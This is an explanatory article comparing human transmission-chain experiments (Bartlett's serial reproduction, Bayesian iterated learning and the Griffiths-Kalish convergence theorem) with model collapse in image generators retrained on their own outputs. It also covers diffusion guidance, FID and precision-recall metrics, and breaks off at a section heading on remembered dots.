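# Do iterated learning and serial reproduction experiments predict model collapse in image generators?

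## Chains of learners and chains of image models

A transmission chain is a line of learners in which each one learns from the output of the one before. The first person studies a drawing, a story or a made-up language and reproduces it. The second person studies that reproduction without ever seeing the original, and so on. Psychologists and linguists run these chains to find out how people change the material they pass on. The material usually moves toward what the learners already expected, and it often gets simpler and less varied.

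Machine-learning researchers have built similar chains from image generators, which turn written descriptions into pictures. They train a model on photographs or drawings, let it generate new pictures, train the next model on those, and repeat. After a few rounds the pictures tend to get worse, more alike, or both, which researchers call model collapse. Because the two procedures look so similar, several researchers have proposed explaining the machine version with the theory of the human one. That proposal is difficult to test on image generators, partly because words such as "learner" and "collapse" mean different things in the two fields.

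### One step of each chain

A *chain* is a sequence of learners, human or machine, in which each learns from or copies the output of the one before. A *generation* is one step in the chain, either one person or one round of training.

Serial reproduction is the oldest version of these chain experiments. Smith (2025) recounts in *Iterated Learning* that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett used it to study memory in a 1932 book. A participant studied an image or a story and tried to reproduce it from memory, and the result went to the next participant. The item can be as simple as the position of a single point, as in *Serial reproduction reveals the geometry of visuospatial representations*.

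In *iterated learning*, each learner sees a number of examples, works out a rule or system behind them, and produces new examples for the next learner. *Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014) defines it as the process by which a behaviour arises in one individual through induction, from watching another individual who acquired it the same way. Induction distinguishes this process from copying. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2008 experiment by Kirby, Cornish and Smith in which participants learned an "alien" language with a label for each scene of moving coloured objects. A participant who had not seen every label had to guess the missing ones from the rest, and those guesses became part of the language that the next participant learned.

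In a *retraining chain*, each model trains on images that the previous model made. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, built one from Stable Diffusion v1.5, a widely used text-to-image model. They took a set of real pictures (Pokémon characters, in one case) with a caption for each, and trained the model further on them. Then they had the new model generate one picture per caption, and trained the next model on those pictures with the same captions. If M₀ is the original model, P the captions and Dₖ the pictures of generation k, one step is:

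Mₖ₊₁ = Finetune(M₀, Dₖ, P), then Dₖ₊₁ = Generate(Mₖ₊₁, P)

M₀ appears in every step. Each round starts again from the same original model, so only the pictures travel down the chain.

| | Serial reproduction | Iterated learning | Retraining chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What arrives | One item, such as a drawing | Examples, such as scenes with labels | Pictures with captions |
| What the learner does | Commits it to memory | Infers a system that could have produced them | Adjusts its weights to fit them |
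| What leaves | A reproduction from memory | New examples from the inferred system | New pictures for the captions |

Other retraining chains differ in whether each generation starts with a new model and whether the training data include real pictures. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained a new model from scratch in every generation and, in some experiments, mixed in real pictures. Other researchers keep training the same model round after round. A *frozen-model loop* involves no training. Models repeatedly process their own outputs, as when one model captions a picture and another draws the caption.

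All of these chains that involve learning have a *bottleneck*, the limited amount of data that passes from one generation to the next. Its size varies greatly. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) transmitted 50,000 passages of text between generations of a language model, by their estimate a thousand times what a typical human experiment passes on. A bottleneck changes the material even when the learner has no preferences. If a certain kind of picture turns up once in every 2,000 and each generation passes on 1,000 pictures, then about six times in ten the sample contains no such picture, and a learner who relies on that sample alone cannot bring it back. This random change and loss of variants, caused only by finite samples, is called *drift*.

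### What a text-to-image diffusion model does

Most of the image generators in question are diffusion models. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) describes how to train one. Each training step adds random noise of a randomly chosen strength to a training image, has the network predict the noise, and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error. This is repeated for hundreds of thousands of steps or more. The network also receives a description of the image, which was a class label such as "malamute" in Ho and Salimans' experiments and is a caption in a text-to-image model.

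To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates how much of it is noise, given the prompt, and the program takes a small step toward a cleaner image. The program repeats this many times to produce the finished picture. In one of Ho and Salimans' set-ups, 256 steps gave a good balance of speed and quality. Since the starting noise is random, the same prompt yields a different picture each time. The diversity that a retraining chain may lose is partly this variation among pictures from the same prompt and partly the variation across prompts.

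Training usually has two stages. *Pretraining* is long and expensive, and uses an enormous collection of captioned images from the web. Models such as Stable Diffusion were pretrained on LAION-5B, in which Alemohammad and colleagues found pictures by several earlier image generators, so a starting point treated as "real" already includes a small proportion of generated images. *Fine-tuning* is a shorter second stage that starts from the pretrained weights and uses a small, specific set of images, typically to teach the model a style. The *base model*, M₀ in the formula above, is the pretrained generator from which fine-tuning starts.

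One setting at generation time matters a great deal for diversity, and that is the *guidance scale*. At each step the network's noise estimate amounts to an estimate of the *score*, the direction in which the noisy image should change to become more probable. During training Ho and Salimans hid the label from the network at random, 10 to 50 per cent of the time depending on the run. The same network can therefore estimate two scores, a conditional one with the prompt and an unconditional one without it. Sampling combines them:

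guided score = unconditional score + scale × (conditional score − unconditional score)

At a scale of 1 the unconditional score cancels out and the program simply follows the prompt as the network learned to. At 0 the prompt has no effect. Above 1 the program overshoots: it pushes the picture further in whatever direction distinguishes images that fit the prompt from images in general. An odd-looking malamute that might pass for a husky becomes much less likely, and a textbook malamute more so. (Ho and Salimans write the formula with a weight w, which is the scale minus 1. Alemohammad and colleagues use a "sampling bias" that comes to 1 divided by the scale, so their value of 0.5 is a scale of 2.)

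When Ho and Salimans raised the guidance scale from 1 to 5 on small ImageNet pictures, the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier can label the pictures confidently, rose from about 54 to 260. FID, which measures distance from the real pictures, got much worse, going from 1.8 to 26.2. FID was best at a scale of 1.1, which is almost no guidance. With strong guidance, individual pictures looked better, but they varied less and their colours became saturated. Users mostly prefer the better-looking pictures, and Yoon and colleagues describe a scale of 7.5 as a common choice.

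### Measuring quality and variety

FID stands for Fréchet inception distance, and it comes from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. An image classifier named Inception converts every picture, real or generated, into a list of numbers that describes its visual features. FID treats each of the two sets as a bell-shaped cloud of points with a mean μ and a covariance Σ, and measures the distance between the clouds. *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs* (2019) gives the formula:

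FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term is large when the average generated picture differs from the average real one, and the second when the spreads differ. A lower score means the generated pictures are closer to the real ones. Researchers sometimes replace Inception with another network (Yoon and colleagues use DINOv2 and still write "FID"), so the scores in different papers are not on a common scale.

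FID mixes diversity with quality. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, compared several versions of one face generator. Two of them had almost the same FID, though one produced good faces with limited variety and the other produced varied faces, nearly all of low quality. The paper therefore measures quality and diversity separately. Around each real picture, in a space of visual features, it draws a sphere that reaches to the third-nearest real neighbour. Together, these spheres mark out the range of the real pictures. *Precision*, the measure of quality, is the share of generated pictures that fall inside that range. *Recall*, the measure of diversity, is the share of real pictures that fall inside spheres drawn the same way around the generated pictures. For the ImageNet classes "lemon" and "broccoli", the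 generator BigGAN had quite a good FID but very low recall. The real pictures in those classes vary so little that missing most of the variation hardly changed the FID.

### What counts as model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the term "model collapse" widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in July 2024. They define it as a degenerative process in which data from one generation of models pollute the training set of the next. In early collapse, the model loses the tails of the distribution (the rare cases), and in late collapse it converges to something that bears little resemblance to the original data, often with much less variance. They demonstrated this in language models and two simpler kinds of generative model. Alemohammad and colleagues did comparable work on images and named the problem Model Autophagy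 Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease.

Researchers have since used the term inconsistently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some concern the model's error on real data, and require any increase, a catastrophic increase, or an increase without limit. Others concern the distribution of the model's outputs: variance shrinks toward zero, whole types of image vanish or blur together, rare cases go missing, or outputs resemble no real data. As a result, researchers can disagree about whether the same experiment shows collapse. In one of Alemohammad and colleagues' experiments with faces, FID doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse, but another group concluded from the same graph that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped growing.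 *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) acknowledges that the field has no general definition yet, and *Context Collapse* (2026) uses two of the eight.

*Model collapse* here broadly means the progressive loss of diversity, quality or both in image generators that train on the outputs of earlier models. Loss of diversity matters most in what follows, because the comparison with human chains gives its clearest prediction about diversity.

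### The proposed comparison

On 19 September 2024, eight weeks after the *Nature* article, the same journal printed a one-page letter by Kenny Smith, Simon Kirby, Shangmin Guo and Thomas Griffiths, *AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission* (2024), which some library indexes list as *Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse*. Three of the four had spent years studying iterated learning in people. Guo and colleagues describe the letter as arguing that a trade-off between compression and expressivity explains why models degrade when they train on their own output, though they mistakenly credit it to Shumailov and colleagues. Compression here means that a language that is easy to learn passes down the chain more reliably, and expressivity means that speakers still need enough distinctions to say what they mean.

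In the same year as the letter, Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, also warned that iterated learning with neural networks could turn into model collapse if researchers ignored how these networks differ from ideal learners. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) calls the two processes closely related but draws a more hopeful lesson from the connection, since human chains also produce languages that are more orderly and easier to learn.

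Nearly all of this concerns language. For image generators the argument needs a more explicit form, and it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Chains of learners converge to the learner's prior.
2. Retraining an image generator on its own outputs is such a chain.
3. The generator's prior is less varied than real images.

Therefore retraining loses diversity.

A *prior* is the probabilities a learner gives to the possible hypotheses before seeing any data. Someone learning a new language may, for instance, think from the start that plurals are likely to follow a rule. The first premise rests on a theorem that Griffiths and Kalish published in 2007. Under this theorem, the prior is the chain's *stationary distribution*, which the chain settles into and further steps leave unchanged. In its exact form, the theorem applies to a *sampling learner*, who picks each hypothesis with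 a probability equal to its probability given the data. The case of a *maximising learner*, who always picks the most probable hypothesis, is more complicated.

Guo and colleagues offer the fullest defence of the second premise, though for text. They argue that the model's built-in tendencies serve as the prior, and that fine-tuning from the same base model each time matches the experiments in which every learner starts with the same expectations. They call this a structural correspondence and do not claim a mathematical equivalence. The third premise is about image generators alone and does not follow from the theory of human chains.

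"Diversity" in the conclusion means *variation within a set*, or how much the images of one generation differ from one another. This can change without a matching change in *variation between chains*, or how much the end points of separate chains differ. If the argument holds for a chain like Yoon and colleagues', recall should fall over the generations until the pictures are only as varied as the prior. Two chains with the same base model and the same captions should also end up about equally diverse, even if one began with far more varied drawings.

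## Why repeated learning converges to the learner's prior

The theorem behind the first premise is about idealised learners, who weigh evidence exactly by the rules of probability. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where a long chain of such learners ends up. They wanted to know why human languages have so much in common, but their proof applies to any kind of material.

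### One step of the chain

Write h for a hypothesis and d for the data that a learner receives. In the case of language, h is a language and d is a set of utterances. The learner starts with a prior P(h), sees d, and uses Bayes' rule to work out the *posterior*, the probability of each hypothesis given the data:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

Here P(d | h), the *likelihood*, is the probability that someone who holds h would produce d. P(d) is the average of that probability over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. The learner then chooses one hypothesis and produces data from it.

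Griffiths and Kalish suggest reading a learner's prior as the amount of evidence the learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. On this reading, a prior need not be innate, or even a belief. Limited memory, experience from elsewhere, or the quirks of a learning algorithm can all make a hypothesis harder to adopt. They also allow for neural networks, where each hypothesis is a function that the weights encode.

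Since each learner sees only the previous learner's data, the next hypothesis depends on the current one and on nothing earlier, which makes the sequence a *Markov chain*. The probability of moving from hypothesis j to hypothesis i is a sum over every data set that could pass between the two learners:

Q(i ← j) = Σ_d P(i | d) P(d | j)

In words, a learner who holds j produces some data, and the next learner picks i after seeing them.

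### The proof

Take sampling learners, who pick each hypothesis with its posterior probability. Suppose that at some point in the chain the probability of each hypothesis j happens to equal its prior, P(j). The probability that the next learner holds i is then:

Σⱼ Q(i ← j) P(j) = Σ_d P(i | d) Σⱼ P(d | j) P(j) = Σ_d P(i | d) P(d)

= Σ_d P(d | i) P(i) = P(i)

The first line swaps the order of the two sums, and the inner sum is P(d) by definition. The second line uses Bayes' rule to replace P(i | d) P(d) with P(d | i) P(i), and the probabilities of all possible data sets under i add up to 1. So the next learner's hypothesis also follows the prior, as does every later learner's, which means the prior is a stationary distribution of the chain.

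A standard result about Markov chains is that a chain has only one stationary distribution, and approaches it from every starting point, if it can get from any hypothesis to any other and does not cycle among them at fixed intervals. The influence of the starting data fades because they enter the chain only once, whereas the prior affects every step.

The same reasoning applies to the data. In the long run, the probability that a learner produces a given data set equals the probability of generating it from a hypothesis drawn from the prior. Experimenters can observe drawings and sentences but not hypotheses, so they can check this version of the result.

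"Converge" here refers to probabilities. The learners in a single chain never stop switching between hypotheses, but over a long stretch the share of learners who hold each hypothesis matches its prior probability.

Griffiths and Kalish also noticed that statisticians had been running such chains on computers for years. *Gibbs sampling* is a way to draw from a joint distribution of several quantities when drawing from it directly is too hard. With two quantities, the program alternates between them, drawing each given the current value of the other. After enough rounds, the pairs occur with the right joint probabilities. A chain of sampling learners makes the same alternating draws, a hypothesis given the data and then data given the hypothesis. The joint distribution it samples from is P(d | h) P(h), so the hypotheses on their own follow the prior, P(h).

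Psychologists use this convergence to measure people's priors. They run a chain, discard the early rounds and treat the later answers as samples from the prior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) describes the procedure and its later use by researchers to estimate language models' priors about proportions, causal strength and everyday quantities.

### An example with two hypotheses

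Suppose there are only two hypotheses. A learner who holds *mostly-a* says "a" with probability 0.8 and "b" with probability 0.2. For a learner who holds *mostly-b* it is the other way round. Everyone gives mostly-a a prior of 0.7 and hears one observation from the learner before. By Bayes' rule, the probability of mostly-a is then:

after hearing "a": 0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.90

after hearing "b": 0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37

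If the first person in the chain holds mostly-b, they say "a" with probability 0.2, so a sampling learner who hears them ends up with mostly-a with probability 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.37, or about 0.48. If the first person holds mostly-a, that probability is about 0.80. The same two probabilities apply at every later step. In the chain that starts with mostly-b, the probability of mostly-a therefore rises from about 0.48 after one step to 0.63 after two and 0.68 after three. In the chain that starts with mostly-a, it falls from 0.80 to 0.73 and then 0.71, and both chains converge to 0.7.

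When 70 per cent of a large number of parallel chains are at mostly-a, equal numbers switch in each direction. A fifth of the mostly-a chains switch to mostly-b in the next step, which is 14 per cent of all chains. Nearly half of the 30 per cent at mostly-b switch to mostly-a, which is also 14 per cent of all chains.

Maximising learners behave differently. After hearing "b", they compare 0.37 with 0.63 and always choose mostly-b, and after hearing "a" they always choose mostly-a. Because each learner adopts whichever hypothesis its single observation favours, the two hypotheses become interchangeable and the chain settles at 0.5. Someone who watched this chain for a thousand generations would conclude that the learners had no preference.

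If the prior of mostly-a is raised to 0.9, a learner who hears "b" still gives mostly-a a posterior probability of 0.69, so every learner chooses it whatever the previous one said. The chain always reaches mostly-a in one step and stays there. This time an observer would conclude that the learners cannot consider mostly-b.

Both distortions arise because a maximising learner uses the prior only to decide which hypothesis is most probable, and the size of that hypothesis's lead has no effect. In this example, any prior between 0.2 and 0.8 gives an end point of 0.5, because none is strong enough to outweigh one observation. Just above 0.8, the end point jumps to 1.

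The amount of data now matters as well. For maximising learners, the long-run probability of mostly-a works out as follows:

| Observations per learner | Prior of 0.7 | Prior of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.98 |

For sampling learners, the values would be 0.7 and 0.9 in every row. The jump to 0.9 in the middle row comes from ties. A learner who hears one "a" and one "b" has no evidence either way, and a maximising learner always chooses mostly-a in that case.

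Griffiths and Kalish worked through a similar case with two partly overlapping languages, whose speakers would say the same thing half the time and make errors in 5 per cent of utterances. By their formulas, sampling learners who give one language a prior of 0.6 end up speaking it with probability 0.6. Maximising learners end up speaking it with probability of about 0.95, for any prior from just over 0.5 to just under 0.95, because they choose the favoured language whenever the evidence is neutral.

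They also linked the maximising chain to a randomised form of the expectation-maximisation algorithm, and inferred that it should centre roughly on the hypothesis with the highest prior. The end point of 0.5 shows that this is a loose guide at best. Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, made the same point with three hypotheses whose priors were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. When maximising learners saw one observation each, the chain settled at a probability of one third for each hypothesis, which did not reflect the prior at all. With two observations each, the probabilities were about 0.83, 0.15 and 0.03.

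### Does the prior decide, or the bottleneck?

The result for sampling learners, first presented in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2005), conflicted with several years of computer simulations. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes how researchers from the late 1990s on had simulated chains of learners with neural networks, grammar-finding programs and other methods. The chains began with random pairings of signals and meanings, and nearly all of them developed compositional languages, in which the parts of a signal stand for parts of the meaning. Up to a limit, they did so faster when each learner saw less of the language.

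The researchers attributed the success of compositional languages to the bottleneck, the small number of examples each learner sees. A learner can recover a general rule from a few examples, but an arbitrary label survives only if the learner happens to see it. Under the theorem, though, the amount of data does not affect where the chain ends up, so if compositional languages come to dominate, the learners must have strongly preferred them from the start.

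In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Mike Dowman, Simon Kirby and Thomas Griffiths traced the conflict to the choice between sampling and maximising. They built a small model in which a language assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, such as verb endings, which allows 256 languages. Four of these are fully regular, with a single class for all meanings. The learners slightly preferred regularity, so each fully regular language had a prior probability of 0.0058, compared with 0.0034 for each fully irregular one. Together, the four fully regular languages had a prior probability of about 2 per cent.

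With maximising learners, the share of regular languages rose to 58 per cent when each generation learned from ten examples, 70 per cent with six and 84 per cent with three. A weak preference for regularity therefore produced mostly regular languages, and fewer examples strengthened the effect. The model could also explain some irregularity. When some meanings came up more often than others, the frequent ones were more likely to stay irregular, much as the most common English verbs have irregular past tenses.

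Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths published the argument more fully in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (2007). They added that if weak and strong preferences lead to the same languages, natural selection cannot act on the strength of the preference. In Kirby's later account of that model, a fairly strong preference and a vanishingly small one gave the same distribution of languages, and only the amount of data changed it.

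The bottleneck can magnify a preference for regularity, but learners must already have that preference. When they had none, Dowman and colleagues' model favoured no language over any other. Griffiths and Kalish also ran simulations with 260 possible languages, four of them compositional. When each compositional language had a higher prior than any of the others, maximising learners who saw one or two examples used only compositional languages. When each had a slightly lower prior, maximising learners never chose one, regardless of how much data they saw. How much the bottleneck magnifies a preference depends on how the hypotheses overlap, as the variation in the two-hypothesis table shows.

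Participants in the debate now largely agree on the mathematics. Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014), in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*, treat sampling and maximising as two ends of a range. As learners become more deterministic, hypotheses with a high prior become more common than their prior would predict. This effect is stronger when data are scarce. By Kirby's count, the long-run outcome in most published models reflects the prior without matching it exactly.

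It remains unclear whether real learners behave more like samplers or maximisers. Griffiths and Kalish support sampling by pointing to *probability matching*, a well-documented habit of choosing each option about as often as it turns out to be right, even though always choosing the most likely one would be right more often. For machines, the evidence is mixed. The same paper notes that training a neural network by gradient descent, the step-by-step weight adjustment that image generators also use, can count as a form of maximising. Language models can behave either way when they answer questions, and *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* proposes a method for telling which a given model does.

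If training an image generator is closer to maximising, the exact theorem does not cover it, and a retraining chain could end up much less varied than the model's prior. It could also end up more varied, as in the two-hypothesis example, where a maximising chain with a prior of 0.7 and 0.3 ended at an even split.

### What the theorem requires

Besides sampling, the proof needs five things:

- All learners have the same prior. P(h) stands for one distribution from the first line to the last. Smith lists chains of learners with different biases among the field's open questions.
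- Learners produce data faithfully, by drawing from P(d | h) for the hypothesis they hold. Someone who passed on only the best or most typical examples would break this condition, and an image generator at a guidance scale above 1 does something similar.
- Learners know how the data come about. The likelihood in Bayes' rule has to be the real one. Suppose that people in the example actually stuck to their preferred sound 90 per cent of the time, while learners went on assuming 80. The sampling chain would then settle at 0.74 instead of 0.7.
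- Each learner has one teacher. Several teachers at once can pull the chain away from the prior.
- The chain cannot get stuck. It must be able to leave every hypothesis, or group of hypotheses, that it enters.

Griffiths and Kalish illustrate the last condition with two languages that have no utterances in common and speakers who never make errors. One utterance then identifies the language with certainty, so all later learners speak the first learner's language, regardless of their prior. If the languages share any utterances or speakers make any errors, later learners can switch languages. Griffiths and Kalish had noted in 2005 that many earlier simulations ran until the language stopped changing. A chain that satisfies the condition never permanently stops changing, so it is unclear whether the theorem applied to those simulations.

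The one-teacher condition can hold in a population as well as in a single line of individuals. Griffiths and Kalish show that in a very large population, where each newcomer learns from one randomly chosen member, the share of people who hold each hypothesis converges to its prior probability. This assumes that no hypothesis makes its holders more likely to be chosen as teachers.

Perfors and Navarro (2014) re-examined another implication of the theorem, that the structure of the world people talk about has no influence on the languages they end up with. In the 2005 version of the proof, this follows from the assumption that the events speakers describe occur independently of their language, so those events cancel out of the sum. If a language affects which events people bring up, a learner has to take that into account, and the events no longer cancel out.

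Guo and colleagues credit Ren and colleagues with a 2024 proof that the theorem applies to language models that learn from their own outputs, provided that their learning from examples in the prompt approximates Bayes' rule. They describe the result as a steady amplification of the model's prior biases. That wording is a little strong for sampling learners, because a bias that the starting data lack can grow only until it matches the prior. It can grow further only if the learners lean toward maximising or one of the other conditions is broken.

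### What sets the speed

The theorem gives the chain's end point but not how long the chain takes to get there. In the two-hypothesis example, the speed depends on the *second eigenvalue* of the table of transition probabilities. This is 1 minus the probabilities of the two possible switches, about 0.48 and 0.20, which gives 0.32. (The first eigenvalue is always 1 and belongs to the stationary distribution.) At each step, the distance between the current probability and the prior shrinks to 0.32 of what it was. A chain that starts at mostly-b is 0.7 away from the prior, then 0.22, 0.07 and 0.02 after one, two and three steps. If the second eigenvalue is close to 1, the chain hardly moves, and if it is exactly 1, the chain stays where it started.

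This number rises with more data per generation, to 0.51 with two observations per learner and 0.95 with ten. A learner who hears ten observations can nearly always tell which hypothesis the previous learner held, and so nearly always adopts it. Switches become rarer by the same proportion in both directions, so they still balance at 0.7. With ten observations, the chain needs about 61 generations to get as close to the prior as it got in three generations with one observation. In Griffiths and Kalish's simulations with ten examples per learner, some languages persisted for hundreds of generations, but over 10,000 generations each language still appeared about as often as its prior probability implied.

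For quantities on a continuous scale there is a neat formula. Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013), in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information*, considered learners who estimate an average, such as the typical pitch of a component of a vowel, from m observations. If σ² is the variance of the observations and σ₀² the variance of the prior, then each generation keeps this share of the distance between the starting value and the centre of the prior:

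c = 1 / (1 + σ²/(mσ₀²))

When the two variances are equal, c is m/(m + 1), and the prior counts as much as one extra observation. With one observation per learner, the distance halves every generation, while with 1,000 observations halving it takes about 690 generations.

This complicates the comparison with image generators, because retraining chains often pass on thousands of pictures and still deteriorate within a few rounds. If the formula is even roughly right, a prior with the weight of one picture cannot be responsible. For a chain to move halfway to the prior in five generations of 1,000 pictures each, the prior would have to weigh as much as about 150 pictures. That seems quite possible for a base model pretrained on an enormous collection. It is harder to assume for a network that starts each generation from random weights, where drift or training errors may explain more of the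 deterioration.

Convergence time grows slowly with the number of hypotheses. In *Convergence Bounds for Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, Rafferty, Griffiths and Klein (2009) studied languages with n yes-or-no settings and found that a chain converges in on the order of n log n generations. Each additional setting doubles the number of possible languages but adds only a little to the convergence time. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) gives an equivalent result, in terms of the number of hypotheses, for how many generations pass before a chain with a fixed amount of data per generation stops learning anything new.

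This convergence depends on each generation learning from the same amount of data. If the sample instead doubled every generation, starting from one observation, the formula implies that about a fifth of the vowel learners' initial distance from the prior would remain, however long the chain ran.

In an experiment with 135 people, Griffiths and colleagues tested how data affects the speed of convergence. Participants saw a horizontal bar and guessed the height that went with it, with feedback during training. The first person in each chain learned an inverse rule, under which longer bars went with lower heights. Each later person learned from the previous participant's answers. People find it much easier to learn that longer bars go with greater heights, so the chains should eventually switch to that rule.

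Participants trained on either four pairs of bar and height once each, four pairs ten times each, or forty different pairs once each. Each group had five chains of at most eleven generations. All five chains with four training trials flipped, after one, three, five, six and ten generations, but only two of the five did in each group with forty trials. The average slope of people's answers also moved toward the expected rule more than one and a half times as fast with four trials as with forty.

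Chains in which learners saw forty different pairs changed no more slowly than chains in which they saw four pairs ten times each, although the theory predicts a small difference. The researchers suggest that people perceive or remember the pairs so imprecisely that repetitions look like new examples to them. The experiment supports the prediction about speed, but with only five chains per condition. It cannot confirm that the chains end at the same point, because six of the ten chains with forty trials were still following the inverse rule when the experiment stopped.

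## What chains of people do to drawings, functions and remembered positions

Frederic Bartlett began his experiments at Cambridge in 1913, about ninety years before the first theorem about chains of learners. He wanted to know how unfamiliar stories and designs change when they enter a new culture. In his serial reproduction chains, each person reproduced a story or a drawing 15 to 30 minutes after seeing it.

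Wagoner, in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (2015), traces one chain of drawings that began with an Egyptian hieroglyph of an owl and ended with a black cat. The third person reversed and doubled the curve of the wing, which made it look like the start of a tail. In later copies the tail sank to where a cat's tail belongs, the beak turned into a ribbon with a bow, whiskers appeared, and small lines on the back became shading.

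The drawings in this chain gained detail as well as losing it. Bartlett found that people often added to an unfamiliar figure until they could recognise it, and only then began to leave things out. If they left out too much, the next people might start adding detail again, and the drawing could turn into a new figure or a decorative pattern.

Stories changed in a similar way. In *War of the Ghosts*, a Native American folk tale, something black comes out of a dying man's mouth. In one chain this became a black thing that flew out, then the man's soul, then his spirit, and in the last version he just died. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings. Bartlett called the general process conventionalisation, because the material came to resemble what the group already knew.

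Bartlett's evidence consists of selected examples, with almost no counting and no statistics. He also chose stories that he expected to change. Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett*, point out that he thought his experimental conditions strongly favoured shortening, and that in an earlier book he had described stories as remarkably persistent within a single group. They see no contradiction, because on Bartlett's theory people transform material that does not fit what they know and preserve material that does.

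Some later researchers found similar changes. In 1947 Allport and Postman showed someone a picture of a white man holding a razor next to a Black man on a subway train. That person described it to a second person, who described it to a third, and so on. Wagoner reports that the razor moved to the Black man's hand in more than half of the experiments. Two years later Ward ran chains with coin designs and found changes like those on real Macedonian coins between the fourth and first centuries BC. Bartlett suspected that luck had played a part.

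### Attempts to repeat the face drawings

Bartlett's most famous series of drawings starts with an ambiguous figure captioned "portrait d'homme" (portrait of a man), which turns into an ordinary face over nine copies. Textbooks have often reprinted the series, but Carbon and Albrecht found in *Bartlett’s schema theory* (2012) that nobody had properly tested it.

They first asked seven students to rate Bartlett's first six copies, shown without the caption, from 1 (not like a face at all) to 7 (very like a face). The average rose from 3.0 to 6.6, so the series does show what Bartlett claimed. They then tried five times to produce the same trend with new participants. Some experiments used serial reproduction, and others used what Bartlett called repeated reproduction, in which each person redrew the same figure several times.

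| Experiment | Method | People | Average rating, first to sixth drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeated | 53 | 3.04 to 2.84 |
| 2 | Serial | 177 | 4.01 to 3.29 |
| 3 | Serial, told to draw "the face" | 36 | 3.21 to 2.57 |
| 4 | Serial, told to draw "the face", 24-hour delay | 6 | 1.86 to 1.14 |
| 5 | Repeated, told to draw "a face", 24-hour delay | 2 | 3.64 to 4.57 |

Only the change in Experiment 2 was statistically significant, and it was opposite to the predicted direction. Experiment 2 was also by far the best test of serial reproduction in the set, with 498 drawings in 83 chains of six. The last two experiments are too small to be conclusive. Experiment 3 had only one chain for each of six starting figures, and although Carbon and Albrecht saw no trend toward faces, their ratings for two of the six chains ended more than a point higher than they began. Perhaps some chains drift toward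 faces, and Bartlett published one of them.

The caption may also matter. Every copy in Bartlett's series included it, but only 13 of the 498 drawings in Experiment 2 kept any part of it. In Experiment 3 most people copied the caption, and the drawings still did not become more face-like overall. A retraining chain such as Yoon and colleagues' is like Bartlett's series in that it reuses the same captions in every generation.

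None of this refutes the theorem, because if a chain ends in something other than a face, a defender can always reply that the participants expected something else. Bartlett's series could not have tested the theorem either, because he had no measure of the participants' expectations apart from the drawings.

### From scattered points to straight lines

In 2007 Kalish and Griffiths, with Stephan Lewandowsky, ran chains on the bar task that they later used to study the speed of convergence. Earlier experiments had shown that people doing this task expect a straight line with a positive slope. Their first guesses tend to follow such a line, and it is also the rule they learn most easily.

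Each participant trained on 50 pairs of width and height, seeing the correct height after every answer. The participant then gave 50 answers without feedback, half of them for new widths, and these widths and answers became the next person's training pairs. The 288 students formed 32 chains of nine generations. Eight chains began with a positive line, eight with a negative line, eight with a U-shaped curve and eight with random pairings.

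Of the 32 chains, 28 ended on the positive line, including all eight that started with it and 20 of the other 24. Even random pairings usually turned into a line within a few generations. However, eleven chains passed on a negative line at least once. Three of them ended on one, two after starting with a negative line and one after starting with random pairings. Another chain had not settled on any function by the end.

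*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, which studies a loop of frozen image and caption generators, cites this experiment as confirming that human chains consistently converge to learners' biases. "Usually" would be more accurate. The exceptions are compatible with the theorem. If people give the negative line a small prior probability, a few chains should be producing it at any moment and should eventually move away from it. Nine generations are too few to tell whether they would. The experimenters wrote that they would need much more data to confirm that the chains had reached their stationary distribution.

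The experiment also cannot show how strongly people prefer the positive line. A share of roughly nine in ten would mean a prior of about 0.9 if learners sample, but a much weaker preference could produce the same share if they maximise.

### Remembered dots

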